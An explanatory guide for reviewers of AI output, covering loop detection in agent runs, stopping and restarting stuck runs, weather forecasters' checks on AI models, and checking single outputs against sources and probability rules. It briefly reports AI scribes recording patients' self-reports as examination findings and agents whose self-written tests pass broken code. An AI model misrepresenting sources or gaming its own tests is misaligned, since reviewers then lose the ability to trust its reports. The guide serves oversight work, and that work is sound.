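A limit eventually ends a looping run, but it doesn't distinguish a loop from a long task. Detection rules are meant to do that, and they differ in what they compare.

For text, Pipis and colleagues count an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times, including overlapping occurrences. If "I am a disgrace." takes up five tokens, a sequence of 30 covers six repetitions, and the answer first counts as looping at the 25th repetition. That is late for someone watching a run, but the researchers were classifying finished answers and had reason to avoid false alarms.

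For tool calls, the simplest rule flags three identical calls in a row. It ignores what the tool returned.

Chen and colleagues compare the results as well. Their rule flags a call if the agent has already made the same call at any earlier point in the run and got exactly the same result. Differences in spacing or argument order don't matter. They call a run looping if it contains at least one such call. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, uses a stricter rule that flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row.

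*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing why agents fail, looks for repeated cycles. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to exactly the state in which the series began, with no shorter cycle inside it. A single action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. A loop is a cycle that repeats the one immediately before it, with the same states and the same actions. The severity of looping in a run is then

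loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles / all actions

Comparing screenshots exactly is impractical for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a clock or a blinking cursor can change the picture. *TIDE* therefore uses an image-recognition model to convert each screenshot into a list of numbers, and treats two screens as the same state if the similarity between their lists is above 0.999.

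A rule for catching reworded repetition has to tolerate differences in wording. It could flag a step that is more than 75% similar to the previous one, where similarity is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both steps. The 75% threshold is a choice, and any threshold involves a trade-off between missed loops and false alarms.

### The rules applied to one log

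Suppose that an agent has to report September sales for a company's North region. When the log begins, the agent is waiting for an export of the sales table. The table labels the region "N" instead of "North", which the agent doesn't know. (The log is invented.)

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | job_status(71) | 35% done |
| 2 | job_status(71) | 80% done |
| 3 | job_status(71) | done, 412 rows |
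| 4 | set_filter(region = North) | 0 rows |
| 5 | clear_filter() | 412 rows |
| 6 | set_filter(region = North) | 0 rows |
| 7 | clear_filter() | 412 rows |
| 8 | search_help("sales rows missing for North region") | no results |
| 9 | search_help("North region sales rows are missing") | no results |
| 10 | search_help("why does the filter return nothing") | no results |

The first three steps are polling, which means asking repeatedly whether a job has finished. They are legitimate, and each one returns something new. Steps 4 and 5 are a reasonable attempt, and so is the search in step 8. Steps 6 and 7 repeat 4 and 5 exactly, while steps 9 and 10 ask the question from step 8 again in other words. The rules give these results:

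| Rule | Steps flagged | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 1–3 | flags the polling, misses every real repeat |
| Same call and same result | 6, 7 | misses the reworded searches |
| Same call and same result four times in a row | none | misses every real repeat |
| Repeated cycle | 6, 7 | misses the reworded searches |
| Wording more than 75% the same | 2, 3, 9 | flags the polling, misses 6, 7 and 10 |
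| 30 tokens appearing 20 times | none | misses every real repeat |

The repeated-cycle rule gives a loop ratio of 2/10, or 20%. Steps 4 and 5 apply a filter and then remove it, leaving the table unchanged, and steps 6 and 7 repeat that cycle.

The similarity rule catches step 9 because six of its seven words, counting the tool's name, also appear in step 8 (86%). Step 10 shares only the tool's name (14%), and a threshold low enough to catch it would flag almost any two searches in a row. Even at 75%, the rule would raise a false alarm if the agent had searched for "sales rows missing for South region" after step 8, which is a different question but also scores 86%.

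Real runs contain the same difficulties. When Qwen3-8B worked with the 4,096-token limit, 30% of the calls that repeated an earlier one returned something new, so a rule that ignored results would have misjudged those calls. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool that changed the arguments slightly or got the same result with different arguments. A rule that flagged near-duplicates would flag both step 9 and step 10. But with the full history, near-duplicates appeared in 76% of Qwen3-8B's runs, and they were more common in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Agents often find something by trying several wordings of a search.

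Comparing results also has weaknesses. If the export tool had returned only "running" in steps 1 and 2, the same-call-same-result rule would have flagged step 2, although waiting was the right thing to do. If a tool puts the time of day into every result, no two results are the same, and the rule misses every loop that uses the tool. Whoever sets up the rule should leave such details out of the comparison and exempt calls that only check on a job.

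A person reading the log can ask what the agent learned from each step. The agent learned almost nothing after step 5, and in all ten steps it never checked which labels the region column contains.

### How often runs loop, and how often looping runs fail

The most detailed figures come from Chen and colleagues, who ran several models on CodeGym tasks. The second column gives the share of runs that looped with the full history, and the other columns refer to runs in which the software could summarise the history:

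| Model | Looped, full history | Looped, summaries | Looping runs that failed | Other runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 47.6% | 11.7% |

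The two Qwen models are small, and Flash and Flash-Lite are Google's lighter versions of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only full-size model in the table. It looped least with its full history, but a loop raised its chance of failing proportionally more than it did for any other model.

Its percentages correspond to 103 looping runs out of 300, of which 49 failed, and 197 other runs, of which 23 failed. A reviewer who flagged every looping run would have caught 49 of the 72 failed runs (68%) and wrongly flagged 54 of the 228 successful ones (24%). A loop is therefore a good reason to look at a run, but a poor reason to reject it unread, because about half of the looping runs went on to solve their task.

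A loop does not necessarily cause the failure that follows, since a hard task can lead to both. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they also trained models not to loop. At each repeated call, the training favoured the first new action that the same agent had taken later in the run. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs that looped fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the share of tasks it solved only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. The share solved rose by about seven percentage points for each of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Loops therefore seem to have been mostly a sign of tasks that the smallest model couldn't do anyway, but to have stopped the larger models from solving some tasks that they could do.

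Loops become more common as a run goes on. With the 4,096-token limit, Qwen3-8B repeated an earlier call and result in 4% of its first five steps, compared with 43% of steps 16 to 20 in the runs that lasted that long. Part of the rise is due to harder tasks taking longer, but a reviewer who can read only some of the logs will still find more loops in the long ones.

*TIDE* reports much lower figures for large models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loop ratio was 0.2% or less in all five of its text-based test environments, while Mistral-7B, a small, older model, reached 63.3% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. These figures differ from the CodeGym results partly because Chen and colleagues count a run as looping after a single repeated call, whereas *TIDE* measures the share of actions spent in cycles that repeat back to back.

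Agents that operate a screen did worse. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for this work, spent 44.8% of its actions in loops on Android phone tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a larger model from early 2025, had a loop ratio of 1.4% on one set of desktop tasks and 21.6% on another. *TIDE* analysed desktop loops and found that, in most of the agents it examined, about half of the looping actions were clicks, typically on a spot where clicking had no effect.

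The highest rates of repeated text come from small models at temperature 0, a setting most providers advise against for reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found loops in 76% of answers from a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and in 37% from one with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on harder contest problems, in 51% of attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the three studies covers the most capable models now in use.

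### Stopping a looping run

The reviewer should first confirm that the run has stopped making progress. One repeated call is not enough evidence, since 54 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs succeeded. The reviewer can compare the last few results to see whether they contain anything new, and check whether the agent is waiting for something outside its control, such as an export or another person's approval. In one test, Chen and colleagues ended each of Qwen3-8B's runs as soon as a detector flagged it as stuck. This cut the number of steps by about 13%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. They ran the test only once, on 300 tasks, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

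The next check is whether the agent has already repeated any actions with side effects. Sending the same invoice ten times does harm, whereas rereading a file only adds to the running cost. A detection rule that compares results can miss these repeated actions, because a mail or payment system often gives each one a new reference number, which makes every result look new.

The agent's log may also be misleading. If a payment goes through but the confirmation arrives too late, the log shows an error and the agent tries again. The reviewer has to look in the outbox, the payment system or the ticket list to see what happened. If each repetition could do more harm, the reviewer should stop the run before checking anything else.

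Stopping the run means stopping everything that belongs to it. An agent may have started jobs that continue without it, and if two agents are passing work back and forth, the one still running may start the other again. Stopping the run is a much smaller step than suspending the whole system, which affects every user.

Before anyone restarts the task, the reviewer should save the log, the model's version, the temperature and the limits that applied. If the software summarised the history, the log should include both the full history and the summary the model received. Anyone investigating the loop can then tell whether the agent repeated a call because the summary left it out or even though the summary included it.

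The reviewer can then restart the task with changed conditions. If nothing changes, the same cause is likely to produce the same loop, as it did when OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restarting its analysis of numbers divisible by 22. The right change depends on what went wrong:

| What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The model repeats the same text | raise a very low temperature, or use another model |
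| The agent repeats calls that have dropped out of its history | split the task into shorter runs, or keep more of the history |
| A tool keeps returning the same error or an empty result | repair the tool, or supply the missing fact |
| Two agents keep reversing each other's work | give one of them the final decision and limit the number of turns |

Some evidence supports switching to another model. Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's work on the two-letter words just before its final loop and had the larger QwQ-32B continue from there. Even at temperature 0, the larger model didn't get stuck and made substantial progress.

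The evidence for raising the temperature is mixed. Doing so reduced repeated text in all the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested. But when Chen and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 for Qwen3-8B's tool calls, the share of looping runs rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, although the agent also solved slightly more tasks.

In the invented sales log, the reviewer would fix the problem by starting a new run and supplying the missing fact, that the table labels the region "N". If the old run had already sent something, the reviewer would also have to state that in the new instructions, or the agent might send it again.

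Correcting the agent within the same run seems to work less well. Chen and colleagues tried reminding Qwen3-8B that it was stuck, and in another test had it criticise its own work before continuing. Runs looped about as often as before (58.7% and 55.3%), and the agent solved slightly fewer tasks. The developer mentioned earlier also had no success redirecting an agent mid-run.

### Why blocking repeated calls is not a cure

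Software can block a call that the agent has already made. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that instead returned the earlier result with a warning. Measured by the calls that the software carried out, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that looped fell from 57.3% to 5.7%.

However, the agent's behaviour hardly changed. It proposed repeating an earlier call in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and in 69.8% without it. It took almost as many steps and solved about the same share of tasks (25.3% compared with 25.1%). The blocker didn't save the model any work, because the model still had to write out every call before the software could refuse it.

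The blocker doesn't remove the causes of looping, so the model is as likely as before to choose the repeated call, and when it does, it gets back a result it has already received and not used. But after training against loops, Qwen3-8B proposed a repeated call in only 13.6% of tasks and needed about a third as many steps. Such training requires access to the model's internals, which most organisations that use a commercial system don't have.

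A blocker can even create a loop. In the sales log, it would have blocked the status check in step 2 and returned "35% done" from step 1. Every later check would have returned the same result, and the agent could have kept waiting for an export that had finished long before.

Blocking is more useful for actions that should happen only once, such as sending an invoice or issuing a refund, since it prevents the harm even if the agent keeps trying. The block should also alert a reviewer, because an agent that keeps proposing the same refund has probably stopped making progress on the rest of its task.

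## Checks that forecasters apply to model output, and which of them carry over

Weather forecasters have for decades reviewed computer output before they could know the right answer. They find out within days whether they were right, and researchers have used the resulting records to measure whether forecasters' corrections help.

Some of the output that forecasters check now comes from AI. Traditional weather models calculate future weather from physics equations, while AI models learn from past data how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put its AI model AIFS into regular operation in February 2025.

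Suppose that on a Thursday in January, a forecaster in Oslo has to issue Sunday's minimum temperature for a town in an inland valley. An AI weather model gives −15°C. (The town and its figures are invented, and the order of the checks is a convenient one, not an official procedure.)

### The model's known faults

The forecaster starts with the errors this model usually makes. In *what you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models*, a briefing for forecasters, Plumridge and Haiden (2025) report that AIFS produces smoother, less detailed maps than ECMWF's physics-based model, tends to forecast too little wind, and lacks some of the physical consistency that equations provide. AIFS, whose grid points are about 32 km apart, improved temperature forecasts a good deal in flat areas, but in complex terrain a physics-based model with a 4.4 km grid improved them more consistently. A forecaster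 therefore has reason to be cautious about AIFS temperatures for a town in a valley.

The smoothness arises partly because developers often train these models to minimise the average squared error. Suppose Sunday's minimum will be −22°C if the sky is clear and −8°C if it is cloudy, and the two are equally likely. A forecast of −15°C is 7 degrees wrong either way, so its squared error is 49. A forecast of −22°C is either exactly right or 14 degrees wrong, so its average squared error is 98. Training therefore favours −15°C, a temperature that neither kind of weather would produce. More than 200 experts discussed this influence of scores on AI models at a workshop in October 2025, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), by the United Nations' weather agency, the WMO.

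Software can correct some known faults before a forecaster sees the output. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, describe a method that this US government centre used for temperature. After each forecast, the software updated its estimate of the model's bias, which is the forecast minus what occurred:

new bias = (1 − w) × old bias + w × latest error

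It then subtracted the new bias from the next forecast. The centre set w at 2%, so one odd day changes the correction very little, but the correction also adapts slowly. If an upgrade suddenly made a model 3 degrees too warm, the software would need about 34 daily updates to remove half of the error.

This method would not improve the forecast of −15°C. The model is 7 degrees too warm on clear nights and 7 degrees too cold on cloudy ones, so its average bias is zero if the two are equally common. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern can still allow for it on a particular night. Norwegian forecasters reported a related fault in their physics-based models, which predict temperatures that are too high on the coldest winter nights (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026, *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*).

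Developers generally train an AI model once and may retrain it from time to time, so a fault usually persists until they release a new version. But when Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 US forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (2024), several thought that AI models continually learn from their mistakes.

### The starting state

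Every forecast starts from an estimate of the present weather, so an error in that estimate affects the whole forecast. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) explains that forecasters lay satellite images over the model's starting state to see where the two differ. In the example, the model's starting state has cloud over the valley and a temperature of −13°C. The satellite image shows clear sky and the town's weather station reports −19°C, so the forecaster has reason to doubt the forecast for Sunday.

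AI models need a starting state too, and they often take it from a physics-based system. The same AI model can give different forecasts depending on whose data it starts from. In *Accelerating Community-Wide Evaluation of AI Models for Global Weather Prediction*, Radford, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2025) ran three AI models from both American and European starting data. They consider it an open question how well such models perform with starting data from an unfamiliar source. The method of fitting the data to the model's grid also affects the forecast. Plumridge and Haiden warn that people who run AIFS themselves from ECMWF's public data will get slightly different forecasts from ECMWF's own.

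### Past weather at the same place

The forecaster can compare the forecast with climatology, the record of what is normal for a place and season. Suppose the town's January minimums averaged −12°C over the past 30 years and the lowest was −33°C. A forecast of −15°C passes easily, and so would −22°C.

The comparison is good at catching gross faults. If a program failed to convert the temperature from kelvin, the forecast would read 258, and nobody would issue it. But the comparison can also count against a correct forecast of record cold, which people especially need to know about, so an unusual value is a reason to look more closely but not enough to reject the forecast.

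A model that always stays near the average will pass this check every time, so someone has to look at many forecasts together to detect that fault. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, distinguishes closeness to what happened on one occasion, statistical agreement over many occasions, and compatibility with the laws of physics. If the town's January minimums range from −33°C to 2°C but the model's forecasts range only from −20°C to −5°C, the forecasts lack statistical agreement, even though each is believable by itself.

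A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. When Storm Ciarán hit Europe in 2023, AI models forecast its track well but generally underestimated its strongest winds, and they sometimes poorly represented the physical processes that strengthened it.

### Whether the values fit together

The AI model also forecasts a dew point of −13°C for the hour when it forecasts the minimum temperature of −15°C. The dew point is the temperature to which air must cool before its moisture condenses, so it can't normally be higher than the air temperature. At least one value is wrong, but the forecaster can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

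A physics-based model calculates its values from shared equations, which prevent many contradictions of this kind. Radford and colleagues point out that most AI weather models have no built-in rule that keeps quantities consistent with each other or from one time step to the next. They also cite research in which AI models mostly behaved as physics would predict, so contradictions may be uncommon, but nothing guarantees this.

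Ben-Bouallègue calls the search for such contradictions falsification. The forecaster compares a single forecast with established knowledge and rejects it if it describes something impossible. A forecast that passes can still be wrong, because −22°C under a clear sky and −8°C under cloud are both physically possible.

Average scores are a poor way to find these errors. Some AI models produce features that look statistically normal but that a meteorologist would recognise as mistakes, and Ben-Bouallègue writes that people usually find them by reviewing individual forecasts thoroughly. Researchers still disagree about whether physical realism can be quantified. Ben-Bouallègue also concedes that some users may not need physical realism, since a forecast with odd details can still be accurate in the ways that matter to them.

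### Change since the previous run

Weather services run their models several times a day, so the forecaster can see how the forecast for Sunday has changed during the week. The table shows one run a day from the AI model and from a physics-based model, and the temperature that the station eventually measured:

| | AI model | Physics-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's run | −12°C | −8°C |
| Tuesday's run | −16°C | −20°C |
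| Wednesday's run | −13°C | −9°C |
| Thursday's run | −15°C | −21°C |
| Measured on Sunday | −21°C | −21°C |

Plumridge and Haiden measure how much a series of forecasts jumps about by adding up the size of every change, including the last one, from the final forecast to what occurred:

total change = |Y4 − Y3| + |Y3 − Y2| + |Y2 − Y1| + |Y1 − Y0|

Here Y4 is the oldest forecast, Y1 the newest and Y0 the actual value. If the forecasts approach the actual value steadily, the total equals the distance from the oldest forecast to the actual value; otherwise it is larger. The AI model's total is 15 degrees for a distance of 9, and the physics-based model's is 35 degrees for a distance of 13.

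The AI model was steadier, but its last forecast was off by 6 degrees, while the physics-based model's was right. The AI model had stayed between the two possible outcomes while the physics-based model switched from one to the other. On Thursday, the forecaster doesn't yet know the final change, but the switching already suggests that the temperature depends on something uncertain, in this case the cloud.

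Some US forecasters interviewed by Wirz and colleagues worried that AI forecasts would jump from run to run. But Plumridge and Haiden report that ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, was about 15% less jumpy than its physics-based model in forecasts of air pressure patterns about 5 km up, although the two were very similar up to three days ahead. That is only one model and one quantity, and the example shows why steadiness is weak evidence of accuracy.

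### Other models and the ensemble

Weather services estimate how uncertain a forecast is by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 51 members. Suppose 36 of them forecast a minimum near −22°C for Sunday, 15 forecast one near −8°C, and none forecasts one near −15°C. The forecaster can then see that the AI model's value is a compromise between two kinds of weather. The split also suggests that a clear night is more likely, with a probability of about 71%.

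AI models can produce ensembles too. ECMWF's AI ensemble has been in operation since July 2025, and its individual forecasts keep more small-scale detail than the single AIFS forecast does.

The forecaster can also compare separate models. Radford and colleagues ran three AI models from different developers, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet. All three learned from the same reconstruction of past weather, so their agreement would not be fully independent evidence. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute's regional model, which uses physics and a 2.5 km grid, is a more useful comparison for a valley.

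### Deciding whether to edit

The forecaster has found a known fault, too much cloud in the starting state, and an ensemble that favours a clear night. These are good reasons to lower the forecast from −15°C to −22°C, but the edit will reduce the error only if the actual temperature is below the midpoint, −18.5°C. A larger edit needs stronger evidence because it moves the midpoint further from the original forecast.

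The best value also depends on how one counts errors. With a 71% chance of −22°C and a 29% chance of −8°C, the three obvious choices compare as follows:

| Forecast issued | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −15°C (no edit) | 7.0 degrees | 49 |
| −18°C (cautious edit) | 5.8 degrees | 41 |
| −22°C (full edit) | 4.1 degrees | 58 |

The full edit has the lowest average error but the highest squared error, because it is 14 degrees wrong if cloud arrives. Squared error suits a user for whom one large mistake is much worse than several small ones. If the format allows it, the forecaster can avoid choosing between the edits by saying that the minimum will probably be about −22°C, but nearer −8°C if the cloud returns.

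### Comparing the forecast with what happened

The station measures −21°C on Sunday. The edit to −22°C reduced the error from 6 degrees to 1, or by 83%. The forecaster can calculate this only because someone kept the model's original value.

One successful edit is weak evidence of skill, because an unskilled edit could also turn out well. If each of a forecaster's edits were as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, the chance that at least 15 out of 20 would reduce it is about 2%. A forecaster who improves 15 out of 20 daily forecasts therefore has reasonable evidence of skill within three weeks, although the evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation implies because the weather on neighbouring days is often similar. Someone who edits a quarterly forecast would need five years to gather the same evidence.

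### Whether editing helps

The Weather Prediction Center's forecasters improved on individual models for many years. Novak and colleagues compared their forecasts with model output and with later measurements. For rainfall they used the threat score, which ignores the many occasions when nobody forecast heavy rain and none fell:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

When predicting at least one inch of rain in the next day, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% better than two American models over the two decades to 2012, and 5% to 15% better than ECMWF's model between 2008 and 2012. The American GFS model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At its long-term rate of improvement, it would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' score.

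Part of the forecasters' advantage came from timing, since they issued their rainfall forecasts three to seven hours after the model output was available. For maximum temperatures three to seven days ahead, the researchers also compared the forecasters with statistically corrected model output that came out four hours after the forecasters' predictions. Between 2007 and 2012, the forecasters' errors were still 4% to 5% smaller.

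Large changes helped more than small ones. In 2012, small changes to that corrected model output improved temperature forecasts by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C) were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and improved the forecasts by about 15% on average. Forecasters presumably made large changes when they had strong reasons to think that the model was wrong, so this result does not mean that they should make their changes larger.

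However, the forecasters did not beat the best automatic forecasts. One combined several models and ensembles, corrected their known biases and adjusted the result for local terrain. In 2012, its score for forecasting an inch of rain did not differ significantly from the forecasters', though it was available about an hour earlier. ECMWF's bias-corrected ensemble average predicted maximum temperature five to seven days ahead significantly better than the forecasters did.

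Baars and Mass (2005) reached a similar result in an earlier study, *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*. They compared human forecasts of temperature and rain at 29 US locations with statistically corrected model output from August 2003 to August 2004. A simple average of three models' corrected output was as good as or better than the human forecasts at nearly all locations, and an average weighted by the models' past performance was better still. The forecasters did best relative to the models on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal.

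Both studies suggest that forecasters should leave ordinary cases to a good automatic correction and look for unusual ones. Novak and colleagues explain that automatic corrections work best on errors that repeat often, because unusual weather provides few past cases on which to base a correction. Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center had begun to use the best available output as a starting point and to change it only when they were confident. For example, they might remove a model that had produced a spurious tropical cyclone, or correct an error specific to one type of weather.

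The 15% improvement from large edits was over the corrected output of a single model. The researchers did not show that large edits would also improve the best automatic forecast, and they called for more evidence. They measured average accuracy over a few years, so their results are weak evidence about the rare decisions that matter most, such as whether to warn a city of a snowstorm.

The two studies also predate AI weather models, and the automatic forecasts that a forecaster has to beat are now better. Plumridge and Haiden report that between July and October 2025, ECMWF's AI ensemble was about 15% more skilful than its physics-based ensemble for both temperature and rainfall. The absolute gain was small, about 5 points for temperature and 3 for rainfall on a scale where 0 is no better than climatology and 100 is perfect. Even so, forecasters can't assume that edits that improved the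 output of 2012 models would also improve today's forecasts.

### What forecasters say they rely on

Forecasters at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute said they judge models mainly by their own experience on shift. Remes and colleagues held workshops with 50 of them in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo between April 2024 and June 2025. After personal experience, the forecasters named discussions with colleagues, organised training, and written reports and online tools that compare past forecasts with measurements.

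The researchers also asked the forecasters to write weather phenomena on notes and place these on a board according to how well they thought models forecast each one and how sure they were. The forecasters were more sure than unsure in 81% of the notes. They rated the models poorly in 60% of the notes, mostly with high confidence, and were less confident when they rated the models well. They were critical of the models' forecasts of showers, fog and wind in mountainous terrain, and more satisfied with those of widespread rain and wind over the sea.

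However, the exercise did not score these confident judgements against measurements, so it does not show how accurate they were. Several match weaknesses that earlier studies had found in the models. The judgements about fog are harder to check, because forecasters often said with confidence that models handle it badly, but weather stations record it only patchily. A reviewer may remember a model's dramatic failures and forget the foggy mornings it forecast correctly.

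The forecasters wanted tools to support their memory. One wanted to look up how the models had performed in similar weather. Others asked for a comparison of forecasts and measurements over the past six hours, or for automatic reports on their own forecasts. They were less interested in summary scores, which average over situations that may have little in common with the one they face.

The researchers also asked forecasters in Bergen and Oslo what it would take to trust AI forecasts as much as traditional ones. The forecasters wanted the AI models to do at least as well in standard comparisons and to produce physically coherent forecasts. They also wanted case studies of extreme weather, information about the training data, and at least 6 to 12 months of using the AI models alongside the existing ones. A shorter trial might miss a whole season and the faults that appear only then.

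The American forecasters similarly worried that AI models would miss extreme events, which are rare in the training data, and that people would rely on the models in situations unlike any in that data. One forecaster expected a physics-based model to perform better in such a situation, since the laws of physics still constrain it. Some also said they would need to see what a model based its forecast on. Wirz and colleagues told 12 of the forecasters only at the end that the product they had reviewed used AI, and none said this made them think less of it.

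Early tests on extremes went better than many forecasters expected, though the worry about extremes is reasonable. Radford and colleagues call the first results surprisingly good but ask for more independent tests. ECMWF found that AIFS improved forecasts of more than 30 mm of rain in a day, particularly outside winter, but that it tends to underestimate wind.

### Which checks carry over to other AI outputs

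None of these weather studies tested the forecasters' checks on other kinds of AI output, so what follows is inference. Two differences limit what can carry over.

Forecasters soon learn whether their edits helped. The forecaster in Oslo knows by Monday how Sunday's edit turned out, and by the end of the winter has seen dozens of similar nights. A doctor who approves an AI-written note may never learn that it left out a medicine. Forecasters say they rely most on personal experience, but experience is much less reliable without this feedback, because a reviewer can repeat the same mistake for years without noticing. An organisation can provide some of the missing feedback by establishing the right answers for a sample of outputs and showing them to the people who reviewed those outputs.

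The other difference is that free text has no climatology and no conserved quantities. A temperature has a normal range, and the laws of physics limit which temperatures can occur together. No comparable check rules out the false statement that the patient with a prawn allergy had no known allergies, because the same statement is true of many patients and contradicts nothing else in the note.

A large batch of outputs can have a normal pattern to compare against even when a single output does not. If an AI system usually files about 6% of letters under housing and suddenly files 30% there, the system or the letters may have changed, and somebody has to read some of the letters to find out which. A reviewer cannot tell from the pattern which letters are misfiled.

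Company sales forecasts are closer to weather forecasts. Suppose an AI system predicts that a shop will sell 500 umbrellas next week. The manager can compare this with past weekly sales, which have never exceeded 240, and check whether the system used the latest weather forecast. Opening stock plus deliveries, minus sales and losses, must also equal closing stock. The actual sales are known a week later.

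Even here, the outcome can mislead, because a reviewer's decision can hide the evidence that it was wrong. If the manager lowers the forecast to 200 and orders only 200 umbrellas, the shop can't sell more than that, so the edit will look right even if 400 customers wanted one. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their edits don't change the temperature.

| Forecaster's check | Does it carry over? | Why |
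|---|---|---|
| The model's known faults | Fully | Reviewers can list the recurring faults of any system, but must revise the list when the provider changes the model. |
| The starting state against fresh observations | Partly | If a system works from supplied data, reviewers can check that the data are current and complete. An answer drawn only from a model's training has no such input to inspect. |
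| Values against climatology | Partly | Numbers have past ranges, and large batches of labels have usual shares. A single piece of free text has neither. |
| Physical laws | Not at all for free text | Text has no conserved quantities. Stock records and accounts have rules that serve a similar purpose. |
| Internal consistency | Partly | Totals must add up and dates must agree, but a consistent text can still be false. |
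| Change since the previous run | Partly | It suits forecasts that a system updates regularly. A language model can also change its answer by chance when nothing else has changed. |
| Comparison with other models | Partly | Disagreement is a good reason to look closer. Agreement says less if the models learned from the same data. |
| The ensemble | Partly | Several answers from one language model may differ, but the share that agree need not match the probability of being right. |
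| The decision to edit | Partly | A reviewer can correct an output for a specific reason, but forecasters learned when to edit from outcomes that many reviewers never see. |
| Verification afterwards | Partly | It works fully where an outcome arrives soon and the review hasn't affected it. Elsewhere, someone has to establish the right answer separately. |

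## Judging one output without a reference answer

A reviewer with a single output and no reference answer can still trace the output's claims to their sources, redo its calculations, check whether its statements are consistent, and compare it with other answers. The reviewer can also write their own answer, but has to do so before reading the output.

### Tracing claims to their sources

If the system worked from documents or a recording, the reviewer can look for the passage that supports each claim. This check immediately exposes a fault that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Three commercial AI scribes wrote notes on the same 142 consultations, and two of them recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, presenting what patients said about themselves as the doctor's observations.

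An output can change the meaning of its source, so finding a source passage on the same subject is not enough to verify it. In one consultation, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the written note recorded this as a definite diagnosis. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "contusion" would have found it and might have passed the note.

Tracing can't show that the source itself is right. It also starts from what the output contains, so it can't reveal what the output left out.

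### Recomputing what can be recomputed

Suppose an AI-written report states that a museum's daily visitors rose from 412 to 515, an increase of 20%. The rise is 103, which is 25% of 412, so the percentage is wrong, probably because the system divided by 515. A reviewer can find this error without knowing anything about the museum. But if the museum started with 421 visitors, not 412, recalculating won't reveal the mistake, so it makes sense to trace the figures to their source first.

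Reviewers can check program code by running it. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as proof that an agent's code was correct, because test results are quicker to read than code. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code.

Several developers acknowledged that this depends on the quality of the tests, and the researchers cite studies of code changes that passed their tests but did not work. The risk is greater when the agent also writes the tests, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may test for the wrong behaviour. A reviewer can guard against this by running at least one case after working out the correct result themselves.

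### Testing whether forecasts fit together

Forecasts about related events have to obey the rules of probability, and a reviewer can check this before anyone knows the outcome. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such rules to find errors in systems whose answers nobody can check directly. In one of their examples, a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must also give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win without doing so.

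Suppose that an AI system answers three separate questions about a central bank's next meeting. The table shows its forecasts and three ways of repairing them (all figures are invented):

| Event | System's forecasts | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cuts its interest rate | 40% | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| The bank does not cut it | 70% | 60% | 70% | 15% |
| The bank cuts it by at least half a point | 50% | 20% | 10% | 50% |

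The bank will either cut the rate or not, so the first two forecasts should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. A cut of half a point or more can't be more likely than a cut of any size, but the system gives it a 50% chance and a cut of any size 40%. A large cut and no cut can't both happen, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 120%.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, but they must obey these rules, so three forecasts that break them can't all be correct. In this example every pair of forecasts conflicts, so at least two of the three are wrong.

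The test doesn't show which forecasts are wrong. Each repair keeps one of the system's numbers and satisfies all the rules, but the repairs contradict one another, so at most one can be right.

A coherent set of forecasts can even be less accurate than an incoherent one. The Brier score measures the error of probability forecasts as the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the bank leaves the rate alone, repair C scores 0.57 and the system's original forecasts score 0.17.

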